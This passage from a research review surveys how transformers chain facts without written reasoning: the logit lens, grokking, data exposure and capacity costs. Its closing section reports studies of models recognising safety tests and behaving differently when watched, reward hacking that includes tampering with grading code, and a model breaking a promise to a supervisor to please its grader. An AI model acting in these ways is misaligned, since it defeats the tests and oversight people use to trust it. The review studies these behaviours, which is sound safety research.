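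After the first pass, the logit lens gave the right bridge entity a probability of almost 100% for both groups. The second pass used the same layers and could recall every individual fact, but the model still usually failed on the second group. This seems to be because the internal state for that group was only loosely similar to the bridge entity's embedding, with a cosine similarity of about 0.27. The logit lens can still identify the entity from such a state because the right name only has to score higher than the others.

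To test this, the researchers moved the state toward the embedding between the two passes, without any further training:

new state = (1 − α) × old state + α × embedding of the most likely entity.

Accuracy on the second group rose from 8% to 26% with α = 0.1, and accuracy on both groups approached 100% at around α = 0.5. This is the clearest evidence for Balesni and colleagues' hypothesis, because the intervention changed only the form of the bridge entity. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) supports the hypothesis with a proof for a highly simplified transformer. If the training data lacks examples that map each bridge entity to itself, the entity's input and output forms remain almost unrelated, and the model can't answer two-hop questions even though it has learned both facts. Adding those examples aligns the two forms, and the model then answers perfectly.

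It is less clear whether these remedies would work in ordinary language models. The looped model in *DiscoLoop*'s test learned to predict only the last token of each fact or question, while a language model learns to predict every token. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained models to predict every token of a synthetic corpus. They tested a standard transformer, a looped one and DiscoLoop's design, which automatically adds the embedding between passes. All of them failed on almost every question whose bridge entity had been absent from the two-hop training examples.

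Zhang and Chen then designed a family of looped models called Baton, which pass the bridge entity to the second loop as a token embedding. Two of the three variants answered these questions almost perfectly when trained only on answers. Training on every token made accuracy rise and then decline. The decline came from the second hop, even though the models could still recall both facts. Putting the bridge entity in the right form therefore isn't always enough to keep the second hop working.

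Other changes to the network have also had limited success. Allen-Zhu tried designs that combine attention with recurrent components, which carry information forward from token to token, but none made two-hop reasoning reliable, even when the facts were in the prompt.

### How new facts connect to old ones

A pretrained model can sometimes use a newly taught fact in a chain with a real one, as Llama did with Nadia and Scala. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, explain how this could work. Suppose finetuning teaches a model that John Doe lives in Tokyo, and the prompt is "The people in the city John Doe is from speak". The researchers propose that three groups of components produce "Japanese":

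- Informative components store the new fact, as changes to their parameters.
- Upstream components process the prompt and activate the stored fact.
- Downstream components turn the result, Tokyo, into the answer, Japanese.

The paper calls the upstream and downstream components together "extractive structures." Finetuning only has to add the new fact, because pretraining has already built the structures that use it.

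To find the informative components, the researchers transferred the finetuned parameters of one component at a time into the original model:

informative score = R(original model with one finetuned component) − R(original model),

where R measures how strongly the model favors the right answer. They used similar tests for the other two groups, and a faster approximation to calculate all the scores.

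In OLMo-7b, an open model, the results matched the two-lookup account. When the new fact came first in the chain, the important changes were in early and middle layers, at the words "John Doe". When the new fact came second, the important changes were in late layers, at the end of the prompt. This is the case when a model learns the name of Tokyo's mayor and has to infer who is mayor of the city with the Senso-ji temple. Ordinary finetuning stored each fact in both places. Finetuning only the early layers helped only with the first kind of chain, and finetuning only the late layers helped only with the second.

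This makes it less likely that the Russ and Hay examples failed only because their facts were in the wrong layers. Tokyo and Scala were already familiar from pretraining, but Hay wasn't. That may also be why late layers could use a new fact about Tokyo, while the upper layers in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* couldn't use facts that had appeared only in isolation during training.

Feng and colleagues measured success by how highly the model ranked the right answer among a set of options. That rank can improve even when the model still doesn't give the right answer. The effect appeared only at certain learning rates.

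Their account makes two predictions about how models acquire these structures. The first is that facts must come before their implications in training. If a model already knows where John Doe lives when it reads which language people in his city speak, it can learn to use that fact to predict the language. Otherwise, it can only memorize the sentence. When the researchers controlled the order of the text in further training, models failed to generalize if all the implications came before the facts.

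The second prediction is that the structures are separate enough from the facts to transfer between models. The researchers moved newly learned structures from one copy of a model to another by adding and subtracting parameters. The second copy then drew conclusions that fit the structures but were false. Both effects appeared in OLMo-7b and in similarly sized Llama, Gemma and Qwen models.

The right order isn't enough, though. Balesni and colleagues mixed facts with the conclusions that follow from them in the training data, so their models must often have seen a fact before its conclusion. The models still couldn't combine the facts about new couples.

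### When the answer appears before the bridge

The two-lookup account implies that a model identifies each bridge entity before the answer that depends on it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Layer-Order Inversion* that this isn't always so. They applied Patchscopes to questions with two to four hops that GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B had answered correctly. On four-hop questions, Llama's final answer became readable at the end of the prompt in layer 4.2 on average, while the first bridge entity became readable at the starting entity's position in layer 5.6 on average.

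This reversal doesn't appear in most of the averages. On two-hop questions, Llama's bridge entity appeared at layer 4.6 on average and its answer at layer 10.1, as the two-lookup account predicts. GPT-J's answer came after the first bridge entity at every chain length. Filtering out unreliable readings reduced the difference on Llama's four-hop questions to less than one layer.

The effect is clearer in individual questions. When both the answer and the first bridge entity were readable in Llama, the answer appeared first in 37% of two-hop cases, 46% of three-hop cases and 70% of four-hop cases. The paper reports no inversion on two-hop questions, but this is true only of the averages.

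Some of these early answers may be noise. Patchscopes can produce common names, such as countries and cities, from early states that contain little information, and a single chance match can make an answer seem to appear very early. Filtering reduces this problem but can't eliminate it.

Liu and colleagues propose that early layers recall many possible facts at once, at several words in the prompt, and that later attention layers select among them. The last few words of a question may trigger recall of a likely answer before the model has worked through the chain. The researchers compare this early recall to intuition.

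They also tested whether the early recall affects the answer. They replaced one internal state at a time with a corrupted version and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell. In GPT-J, it fell more when they corrupted early states at the last few words than at the starting entity. In Llama 3 8B, the stronger model, the last words mattered much less. So an answer can be readable in early layers without having much effect on the model's output.

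These results contradict the strict view that a model can't recall the answer until it has identified every bridge entity in turn. Models could still chain facts across layers while also making early guesses. Lindsey and colleagues found both a chain and a shortcut in their example, and the balance between them may depend on the model and the length of the question.

Both accounts can also explain back-patching. A later state might help because it contains the bridge entity, which early layers can use to look up the next fact, or because it already contains traces of the answer and strengthens them. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could insert a state that represents John Lennon but comes from a prompt unrelated to his marriage. If the model then answered "Yoko Ono", it would have had to look up the second fact.

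## What must training contain for chains to form?

Small transformers can learn to chain facts if their training data contain many statements that combine two facts. They can then answer questions that combine facts in new ways, but mostly when those facts appeared in other combinations during training. If a fact appeared only on its own, the model usually can't use it as the second step of a chain. These results come from models trained from scratch on invented facts, so the researchers know everything in the training data. Commercial models chain real facts much better than these results suggest. This may be because ordinary text often combines facts, but there is little direct evidence for that.

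### Learning to chain long after memorizing

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained eight-layer transformers on a mixture of atomic and inferred facts. An atomic fact is a single link, such as "Barack's wife is Michelle" or "Michelle was born in 1964". An inferred fact, such as "Barack's wife was born in 1964", combines two links without naming the bridge entity, Michelle. The actual data used meaningless symbols, with 2,000 entities and 40,000 atomic facts.

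The training data included every atomic fact, but 5% of them, the isolated facts, appeared only on their own. The other 95%, the exposed facts, also appeared in combinations. The researchers left some combinations of exposed facts out of training and tested the model on those, as well as on combinations of isolated facts.

After about 14,000 training steps, the model had memorized more than 99% of its training data, but its accuracy on new combinations of exposed facts had never passed 9.2%. With further training on the same data, that accuracy climbed to almost 100% over roughly 50 times as many steps, a delayed generalization that researchers call grokking. On combinations of isolated facts, accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps.

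How quickly a model generalizes depends on the ratio

φ = inferred facts in training / exposed atomic facts.

The model needed the long training described above when φ was 7.2, but when φ was 18, it scored 96.7% on new combinations before it had finished memorizing. Adding more entities at the same ratio made no difference. *Grokking in the Wild* (2025) puts the threshold for this kind of model at around 3.6 to generalize slowly and up to 18 to generalize faster, and applies it to each relation separately.

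Wang and colleagues explain the effect of the ratio by counting what the model has to store. With A exposed facts, memorizing everything takes A(1 + φ) entries. Chaining takes at most 2A, because the lower layers hold one copy of each fact for the first lookup and the upper layers hold another for the second. With 38,000 exposed facts and φ = 7.2, memorizing takes 311,600 entries and chaining takes at most 76,000.

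The model memorizes first, but weight decay shrinks its parameters during training and favors solutions that need less storage. Stronger weight decay made the model generalize sooner, as this account predicts. The account also explains why the model failed on isolated facts, since training never pushed the model to copy them into its upper layers. But by this count, chaining needs less storage than memorizing as soon as φ passes 1, well below the reported thresholds, so storage is probably not the only factor.

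*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) gives a somewhat different account, based on transformers that share parameters between layers. On familiar kinds of combination, these models used the same internal path before and after grokking. The paper describes grokking as fitting memorized facts into an existing structure, and warns that a grokked model may handle new facts less well than researchers expect.

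### Why comparison works for isolated facts

Wang and colleagues got a very different result with comparisons. They gave 1,000 entities 20 attributes each, such as age, and trained a model on the individual values and on statements about which of two entities is younger. The model again needed long training, but then it could compare two entities correctly even when their ages had appeared only as isolated facts.

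Comparing two ages, like adding two recalled numbers, doesn't require chaining. The lower layers can retrieve both ages at the same time, so the upper layers only have to compare them. This takes only one copy of each fact, and the lower layers store every fact, including the isolated ones.

This may also explain why Allen-Zhu and Li's models were much better at comparing two people's birth months than at comparing the luckiness of their majors. The second task contains a hidden chain, because the model has to recall each person's major and then that major's score before comparing the scores.

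In a harder version of the task, Wang and colleagues left some entities' values out of the training data and compared those entities only with others whose values were stated. To compare two entities with missing values, a model had to find other entities that connected them. A small transformer trained for a long time scored 99.3%, and it had inferred most of the missing values. This is good evidence that training itself can combine premises and store the result, one of the two routes to out-of-context deduction that Evans described.

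The researchers also gave the task to GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the facts in the prompt. Both scored near or well below the 33.3% expected from guessing, even when they could reason in writing. Gemini often lost points by replying that the answer couldn't be determined. These models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do with facts in a prompt.

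### The position of a fact in the chain

Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, used the same kind of data but also tested chains that mix exposed and isolated facts. Their model went through three stages. It memorized the training data, then learned to answer new questions about exposed facts, and much later learned to use isolated facts as the first step of a chain:

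| First fact | Second fact | Can the model chain them? |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed | Exposed | Yes, from the second stage |
| Isolated | Exposed | Yes, from the third stage |
| Exposed | Isolated | No |
| Isolated | Isolated | No |

The researchers then tested whether a fact has to appear in a particular position. For some exposed facts, they removed every training question that used the fact as the second step. The model still saw these facts on their own and as the first step of other chains. It failed every kind of question that needed them as the second step, but its other answers were unaffected. Facts that appeared more often as the second step also became usable earlier in training.

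This is the clearest evidence that chaining depends on exposure, because only the position of the facts changed. But the model doesn't need to have seen the particular chain in the question. Once a fact has served as the second step in some training questions, the model can use it after a different first fact.

More surprisingly, when Ye and colleagues trained the model only on two-hop questions, without any single facts, it still learned to answer new ones, although more slowly. Training on one-hop questions was therefore not necessary for chaining in this setting, and being able to answer the two one-hop questions is not enough for it.

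The ability to use isolated facts as the first step is fragile. It appeared when they made up 5% or 20% of the total, but not when they made up 50% or 70%. It also disappeared when the training data no longer stated the exposed facts on their own. Ye and colleagues think that the model gradually comes to represent bridge entities from isolated facts the way it already represents those from exposed facts. They call its success illusory because it relies on representations learned from other facts. That seems too harsh, because the model still uses one fact to reach the bridge entity and another to reach the answer, which is what the deduction requires.

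Three-hop questions followed the same pattern. The model could handle an isolated fact only at the start of the chain, and both later facts had to be exposed. A larger model with 1.5 billion parameters also went through all three stages on two-hop questions, although its accuracy with isolated first facts fluctuated a lot.

### The cost of a second copy

If a model must store a fact twice, once for the first step and once for the second, learning to chain should take more of its capacity. Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* by measuring how much information their models had stored.

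They invented up to 250,000 people, each with 17 relations to other people, such as a boss or a best friend, and 4 other properties, such as an employer. That makes 21 facts per person. Each of the 17 relations leads to someone who also has 21 facts, so there are 17 × 21 = 357 two-hop questions about each person. A model could answer them in three ways:

| Method | Entries to store per person | Questions it can answer |
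|---|---|---|
| Memorize every answer | 357 | Only those in the training data |
| Store the facts twice, once for each step | Up to 42 | New ones, if both facts appeared in the right positions in training |
| Store the facts once and use them for both steps | 21 | Any, if the model knows both facts |

An ordinary transformer can't easily use the most economical method, because the text passes through each layer only once.

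To find out which method the models used, the researchers relied on Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate that a transformer can store about 2 bits per parameter. They calculated how much a model had stored as

stored information ≈ information in the dataset − information the model still gets wrong.

Both terms depend on the method. For example, the dataset contains more information if the facts count twice. For models that answered two-hop questions immediately, assuming two copies of the facts gave figures close to 2 bits per parameter, a much better match than either alternative. For models that wrote out the intermediate step, the results were closer to those expected from a single copy.

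A model with room for a million single facts might therefore have room for only about half a million that it can use in either position in a chain. Chain of thought avoids the need for extra storage, because the model can look up both facts in the same layers.

The capacity evidence is indirect. The same models stored only about 1.6 bits per parameter when trained on one-hop questions, so the 2-bit figure isn't exact. Attempts to read the bridge entity from the models' internal states found no clear difference between models that seemed to chain facts and models that seemed to memorize answers.

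Their tests on new questions are more convincing. They removed seven kinds of item from the two-hop training questions, one kind at a time, while keeping all the one-hop questions. The models could answer new questions when the researchers had removed only complete questions, but not when they had removed a person, a relation or a fact from one of the two positions. This agrees with Ye and colleagues' findings about the second step but not the first, where Ye's model eventually learned to use isolated facts. That ability depended on the mix of facts and on very long training, so the difference isn't too surprising.

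A model may not learn to chain even when its training data contains many combined facts. When Johnston and colleagues gave each person only four relations and four properties, some small models memorized two-hop answers one by one and barely learned the single facts. The researchers think these models got stuck because memorizing two-hop answers reduced the training loss faster at first but used up the capacity needed for the single facts. In their view, the models would have done better by chaining, but to get there they would have had to lose answers they had already learned.

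### Longer chains need more examples and more layers

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained a 12-layer GPT-2 on short profiles of invented people and on questions such as "Who is the instructor of the teacher of Jennifer?" In their larger dataset, there were 500 people with 20 relations each. All the questions started from the same 100 people, so the number of possible questions with k hops was 100 × 20ᵏ. This is the smallest training set they tested that gave more than 80% accuracy on new questions:

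| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions needed | Share of possible questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 16 million | 2 million | 12.5% |

With half as many questions, the model scored only 5% on three hops and 6% on four. Yao and colleagues conclude that the data requirement grows exponentially with the number of hops. Three chain lengths are weak evidence for an exponential curve, and they tested only one training set for two hops, so two hops may need less data than they used. In a smaller dataset, the requirement rose fivefold from two hops to three and fourfold from three to four. The increase is steep, but the share of possible questions that the model had to see fell in both datasets as hops were added.

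These results are compatible with the idea that a model must see facts combined during training before it can chain them. The larger two-hop dataset had about 2,000 possible second steps, so each appeared around ten times in the 20,000 training questions. The new questions combined facts that the model had already seen in other combinations.

Most of the extra data seems to go toward covering different combinations of relations. When the researchers allowed only one relation for each of the first two hops, the model learned four-hop questions from just 20,000 examples. The chains still had four hops, but far fewer combinations of relations were possible.

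Training on easier questions first also reduced the data needed. A model that started with two-hop questions, then added three-hop and finally four-hop ones, needed 100,000 four-hop questions instead of 2 million, or 232,000 questions in total including the easier ones. Mixing all the questions together from the start gave only modest gains, so the order mattered. Larger versions of GPT-2 and a pretrained version still needed much more data for longer chains.

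Longer chains also required more layers. Yao and colleagues trained shallower models on the smaller dataset, with enough data for the 12-layer model to succeed:

| Hops | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| 3 | 13% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 25% | 38% | 83% | 95% |

The researchers also prove a lower bound on the number of layers, assuming that where the model directs its attention doesn't depend on the person in the question:

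L ≥ k / (8pdH).

Here L is the number of layers, k the number of hops, p the number of bits in each internal value, d the width of the network and H the number of attention heads. For some sets of relations, a model of fixed width must therefore get deeper as chains get longer. But the bound is too weak to explain the table. With 16-bit values and the width of GPT-2, the denominator is about 1.2 million, so four hops would require only a few millionths of a layer. The evidence that short chains need several layers comes from the experiments.

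### Exposed and held-out people

Karmim and colleagues tested exposure with text that looks more like natural language. They extended Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies of 100,000 invented people by giving each person a friend and an enemy. They split the people into two groups of 50,000, with each person's friend and enemy in the same group as that person. Both groups had biographies that stated single facts in several wordings. Only one group, the exposed people, also appeared in statements that combined two facts.

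After pretraining, the researchers finetuned the models on one-hop and two-hop questions about three quarters of the exposed people. They then tested the models on the remaining quarter and on the held-out people. A typical two-hop question is when someone's friend was born.

With biographies alone, the models recalled 97% of single facts but got only about 1% of two-hop questions right. Adding two-hop questions to finetuning raised this to 8% for exposed people and didn't help with held-out people. The researchers then tried adding nine kinds of text to pretraining. Some were ordinary sentences, and others were structured records that labeled the person, relation and value. The added text could name the bridge entity ("Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford") or leave it out ("Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford"). In every version that included combined facts,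 those facts made up 70% of each training batch.

| Text added to pretraining | Two-hop accuracy, exposed people | Two-hop accuracy, held-out people |
|---|---|---|
| Records of single facts | 1% | 1% |
| Sentences without the bridge | 54% | 1% |
| Sentences with the bridge | 2% | 2% |
| Records without the bridge | 71% | 1% |
| Records with the bridge | 2% | 2% |
| Records with and without the bridge | 69% | 1% |
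| Sentences with and without the bridge | 68% | 1% |
| Sentences and records, with and without the bridge | 76% | 1% |
| All of the above | 71% | 1% |

A Llama-style model of the same size gave similar results, with a best score of 78% for exposed people and no success with held-out people. Karmim and colleagues conclude that exposure during pretraining is necessary for chaining.

The 76% is weaker evidence of chaining than it seems. The finetuning questions did not include the exposed people in the test, but the combined statements in pretraining did. A model that had read that Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford could simply recall this when asked where Halloway's friend was born. The best model's composition rate was also 60%, lower than its overall accuracy. Taken at face value, this means it did better on questions when it got at least one of the single facts wrong than when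 it got them all right, which is hard to explain if it was chaining those facts.

Memorization would also explain why statements that name the bridge did not help on their own. When a sentence includes "Delia Crane," a model can predict "Ashford" from her name, so it gets no practice at producing the answer without it. Three-hop accuracy was about 1% under every condition, even for exposed people, as expected if the models were recalling two-hop statements. Karmim and colleagues suggest that the models learned associations about particular people instead of a reusable way of combining facts.

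If so, the failure on held-out people is also less informative, because these models may never have learned to chain facts about anyone. The experiment then can't show whether a model that had learned to do so would still need exposure to each person. The experiments by Ye and colleagues and by Johnston and colleagues are better evidence, because their models could answer questions about combinations absent from the training data.

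The evidence suggests that ordinary transformers with ordinary training usually need exposure, but other models or training methods can work without it. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, for example, extra training of the upper layers on single facts let a model use many isolated facts as the second step, and so did a looped design.

### Adding conclusions to the training data

Another way to supply combined facts is to have a model work them out before training. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, put the training documents in a model's prompt and asked it to write down what followed. They then finetuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on the documents and these conclusions.

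One method was to rephrase or reverse a single sentence. Another was to take one document and look for conclusions that followed from it together with all the other documents. This relies on models reasoning much better about statements in their prompt than about statements they learned in finetuning.

The researchers tested the method on the fictional celebrities from the Reversal Curse study. After ordinary finetuning, the model almost never chose the right name for a reversed question. With the conclusions added to the training data, it chose the right name nearly every time, about as often as when it had all the facts in its prompt.

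They also built a set of 110 categories of animals and objects, replacing the real words with invented ones. A model might learn that gruds are abmes and that abmes are rony, then have to infer that gruds are rony. The added conclusions substantially improved accuracy on these questions and on reversals, often raising it above the accuracy achieved with the documents in the prompt. Questions were still hard when the only fact the documents gave about a category was which larger category it belonged to.

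Ordinary finetuning did somewhat better than chance at reversals in this richer dataset, unlike with the celebrities. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that models can also use related facts to reach the answer. For instance, a model that has read "birds include eagles" might use "eagles have wings" to guess by association that eagles are birds, although this isn't a valid deduction.

The method seems to store more conclusions rather than teach a general skill of drawing them. The deduction takes place in the prompt, before finetuning, and the finetuned model then has to recall or rephrase the conclusion. Lampinen and colleagues similarly describe the process as making hidden information more explicit and easier to access.

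To show that the method teaches a general skill, researchers would have to add conclusions for some facts and test the model on others. Similar earlier experiments had poor results. In the Reversal Curse study, training GPT-3 on facts about some celebrities in both orders didn't help it reverse facts about the rest. In Balesni and colleagues' experiments, training models on two-hop answers for some triplets didn't help them combine the facts about the others.

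Storing conclusions is still useful when the number of likely questions is small. Longer chains take much more capacity to store because the number of possible conclusions grows quickly with length. In Yao and colleagues' larger dataset, 100 people with 20 relations each yield 16 million four-hop conclusions.

### Does ordinary text supply the exposure?

Commercial models combine real facts far better than small transformers combine isolated ones. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, correctly answered 60% of Greenblatt's two-hop questions without written reasoning, though its training data probably contained few of the fact pairs involved. This is compatible with Ye and colleagues' findings, because their model needed each second fact to appear in some chain, but not necessarily the one in the question. The exposure a model needs therefore depends on the number of facts rather than the much larger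 number of possible pairs.

Ordinary text could easily provide it for common facts. If a biography says that a singer left her village for the capital and then mentions Lisbon, it relies on the fact that Lisbon is the capital of Portugal without naming Portugal. Ye and colleagues argue that most entities in real text appear in richly connected contexts like this, and only a minority appear in isolation. But they didn't measure this in a real corpus, and describe their findings as only preliminary guidance about large language models.

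Several results from pretrained models fit this explanation. Llama 3 8B could sometimes combine a new fact about Nadia with a real one about Scala, but not two new facts about Russ and Hay, as the table of exposed and isolated facts predicts. Exposure might also explain why models do much better when the bridge entity is a country than when it is a year. Writers often mention a country's capital or language without repeating the country's name, but they rarely refer to a year's prizewinners through someone's date of birth.

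Feng and colleagues' results fit less well, because OLMo-7b could make some use of a new fact about Tokyo as the second step of a chain, although the fact had never appeared in that position. For a pretrained model, it may be enough to have seen the entity in other chains, even if the fact is new.

Ordinary text may also help in ways that don't involve combined facts. The real-language experiments in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* suggest that pretraining already gives large models something similar to examples that map each bridge entity to itself. Such examples are necessary in the simplified setting of *Feature Resemblance*, but not in general, since Wang and colleagues' models learned to chain without them.

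If every chainable fact takes up extra capacity, the advantage of pretraining should be smallest for obscure facts, because they appear in few chains and a model gains little by storing them twice. Greenblatt's scores give mixed support. Opus 4 did better on a set of better-known facts, but Gemini 3 Pro did slightly worse.

Ordinary text may not be enough by itself to teach models to chain facts. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2*, even the largest models, trained on good public text, could barely chain two facts that were in the prompt. Commercial models may do better because they are larger and are trained on more text, or because companies add data that public collections lack, such as worked examples of reasoning.

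Karmim and colleagues also leave open whether related facts in natural text could replace deliberate exposure. Researchers could test this on a model with public training data, such as OLMo. They could count how often the training text uses each fact as the second step of a chain, then check whether the model chains the facts used this way more often more reliably. They would have to compare facts that the model recalls equally well when asked directly, because facts that appear in many chains also tend to be better known.

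## What does this ability mean for overseeing AI systems?

Developers oversee AI models partly by testing them before release and partly by reading what they write. Out-of-context reasoning could weaken both checks. A model might use what it read about safety tests in training, even if the prompt never mentions a test. It might also work through a problem without writing down any steps. Experiments show that training documents can change how models behave, though much of the change seems to come from imitation or association rather than deduction. As models' latent reasoning has improved, there is less reason to hope that they will have to write down any difficult reasoning.

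### Situational awareness

Berglund and colleagues designed their chatbot experiments to study situational awareness. By their definition, a model is situationally aware if it knows in technical detail how developers build and test models like itself, can tell which stage of that process it is in, and knows that these facts apply to it. To explain the last condition, they imagine that Brad Pitt wakes up with amnesia and reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt needs daily medication. He won't look for the medication until it occurs to him that he might be Brad Pitt.

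Models train on public text that includes papers and code describing safety tests. A situationally aware model could therefore pass a safety test on its first attempt, then behave differently after release. The researchers note that this would be catastrophic only if the model also had goals that conflict with ours and could plan well over long periods. They tested for neither, and they add that even a perfect score on their chatbot tasks would not show a dangerous level of situational awareness.

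Public text about AI is also full of contradictions, so a model would have to work out which sources to trust. In their Experiment 2, the researchers trained GPT-3-175B on conflicting descriptions of 60 chatbots from two fictitious news outlets. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also showed which outlet was right. When one outlet was right 75% of the time, the model gave that outlet's version for 92% of the other chatbots. But the model only had to recall a description, not act on it.

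### A hidden source of reward

Experiment 3 used reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's replies and training makes high-scoring replies more common. Berglund and colleagues first finetuned two copies of LLaMA-7B on their chatbot descriptions, but removed every description of the German-speaking Pangolin from one copy's data. They then trained both copies to write film reviews as Pangolin, using prompts in English that didn't mention German. The score was

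reward = sentiment + 10 × (1 if the reply is in German, 0 if not),

where sentiment runs from 0 for a negative review to 1 for a positive one. The copy that had read about Pangolin reached an average reward of 9.16 and soon replied in German about 88% of the time. The other copy learned to write positive reviews, never discovered the bonus for German and stayed at 0.95.

The descriptions didn't mention any reward, so the model can't have deduced that German would be rewarded. More likely, reading that Pangolin speaks German made it reply in German now and then, and reinforcement learning made those replies more frequent. Even one German reply in 200 could be enough, because it receives about ten times as much reward as the best English review. An effect too weak to show up in an accuracy test could therefore still matter if later training rewards it. By the end of training, the model also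 tended to use German when the prompt named other chatbots, so it was no longer following the descriptions.

### Recognizing a chatbot, or a test

The prompts in Experiment 3 named Pangolin, but a model would have to recognize most safety tests from their contents, which is abduction. To test a simple version of this, Imran and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on descriptions of the chatbots Pangolin, Albatross (which gives only wrong yes-or-no answers) and Axolotl (which uses words that begin with vowels). They then showed each model a conversation in which its own earlier replies seemed to fit one of the chatbots, and asked the model what its name was and how it behaved.

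After seeing one or more German replies, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time. But it had already done so 49% of the time without seeing any replies, so the German replies explain only part of that figure. GPT-4o failed to identify the other two chatbots, and seeing Axolotl's replies made it less likely to give Axolotl's name. GPT-4o mini didn't show the ability. The names Albatross and Axolotl take more tokens to write, which may have made them harder to produce, but GPT-4o was also worse at describing how those chatbots behave.

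When Imran and colleagues gradually trained GPT-4o to use words that begin with vowels, it at first became more likely to say that it was Axolotl, with the likelihood peaking after the second round of training. By the sixth round, the model gave the name less often than before the training, although it behaved much more like Axolotl. The researchers suggest it may have been forgetting the descriptions.

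The paper proposes two explanations for the successes. The model might infer that the replies come from a chatbot that answers in German, then recall which chatbot does that. Or it might simply have learned to associate German text, the description and the name "Pangolin" with one another. The second explanation involves no deduction, and the experiments don't rule it out.

Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, found that 24 of 37 open models could recognize real tests better than chance. The best scored 0.714, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. However, the study's measures of recognition, behavior and controllability were only weakly related, and just one of the 15 correlations between them was statistically significant.

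A forum post, *where we are on evaluation awareness*, describes more striking cases. While Apollo Research was testing Meta's Muse Spark, the model mentioned Apollo and METR, another organization that evaluates AI models, in its chain of thought. It seems to have been applying knowledge from training, but the testers could see this in its written reasoning. According to the post, Anthropic's Mythos recognized tests and adjusted its behavior without any sign of this in its written reasoning, and researchers discovered it only by examining the model's internal states.

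### Reading about AI

Several studies finetune or pretrain models on documents about AI and then measure how their behavior changes. The change counts as deduction only if the new behavior follows from the documents combined with something else the model has learned. For example, if a model is trained on documents that describe Claude exploiting flaws in its scoring, and has also learned that it is Claude, it can infer how it is supposed to behave. A model can copy a described action without making this kind of inference.

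Hu and colleagues tried to rule out copying by leaving demonstrations of reward hacking out of their training documents. One set of documents described Claude as reward hacking often, and the other said it never did. Their largest model reward hacked 4.7% of the time before training, 9.1% after training on the first set and 3.5% after training on the second. Both sets mentioned reward hacking about equally often, so exposure to the topic alone can't explain why the rate rose in one case and fell in the other. But the models could reason in a scratchpad before answering, so this isn't a test of latent reasoning. Further training that was more realistic removed nearly all of the increase in the most harmful behaviors, such as tampering with the code that grades an answer.

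Copying is a bigger problem in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), in which Tice, Radmard and colleagues pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters and asked them to choose between an acceptable and a harmful action in various scenarios. An ordinary model chose the harmful action 45% of the time. Adding documents about badly behaved AI systems raised this to 51%, and adding documents about well-behaved ones lowered it to 9%. However, for each question, nearly 3,000 documents of each kind described an AI system in a similar situation taking one of the two actions. On questions with no matching documents, the bad examples made no difference, while the good ones still reduced harmful choices from 40% to 6%. The models can't have copied those answers from matching documents, but a general expectation that AI systems behave well would produce the same result without any deduction.

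*Behavioral Couplings* shows that training a model to display one trait can bring out a second trait that earlier training documents linked to the first. Researchers first trained models on documents about a character called Ducky, who explains science in the style of a rubber duck and discourages people from having friends. The documents alone had no visible effect. But when the researchers then trained the models to explain science like Ducky, the models also began to discourage friendships. Across three characters and two models, the trait that the models hadn't been trained to show appeared in 23–93% of responses. Training on a similar trait that the documents hadn't described, such as explaining science like a teacher, brought it out at most 10% of the time.

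The researchers then added documents about a second character, who discourages friendships and recommends whisky. After training only on the rubber-duck style, the model recommended whisky in 64% of responses. The model combined information from separate documents, but this isn't a valid deduction, because two characters can share one trait without sharing the others.

*Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) trained models on different descriptions of people who use AI. Copies of Qwen3-32B trained on documents saying that most users exploit others attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other copies. A model could reasonably infer from such documents that a particular user is probably exploitative, but these copies also became less trusting of people in general, which doesn't follow from a claim about AI users. The shift in beliefs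 remained when the researchers suppressed descriptions of how AI assistants behave, so imitation of those descriptions is an unlikely cause.

The best evidence that models act on a learned claim comes from Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. One copy of each version read that its grader, the program that scores its work, rewards finishing a task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. A second copy read the reverse. The researchers then gave the models a task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. They broke it this often:

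| Version of o3 | Documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents in which the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

An accompanying post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), explains why the study needed two opposite sets of documents. A single set might change behavior by making an action more prominent, or by convincing the model that users want it too. In the study, both copies read about honesty and finishing tasks, and the documents differed only in who wanted which. The gap of 78 percentage points in the late version therefore depends on the content of the claims.

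To act on these claims, the model has to combine what it learned about the grader with the situation in the prompt, which is close to deduction. But it often wrote this reasoning out, so only the premise was reliably out of context. The late version had already been breaking the promise at close to the 87% rate, so the documents didn't make it less honest. Their main effect was that it kept its word after learning that the grader rewards honesty.

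Effects like these can also depend on later training. Baines and colleagues found that a Gemma 4 model that had earlier been trained on their trading charter followed it 34 percentage points more often than a control model after ordinary finetuning, but only 8 points more often after reinforcement learning without written reasoning.

### Does difficult reasoning have to be written down?

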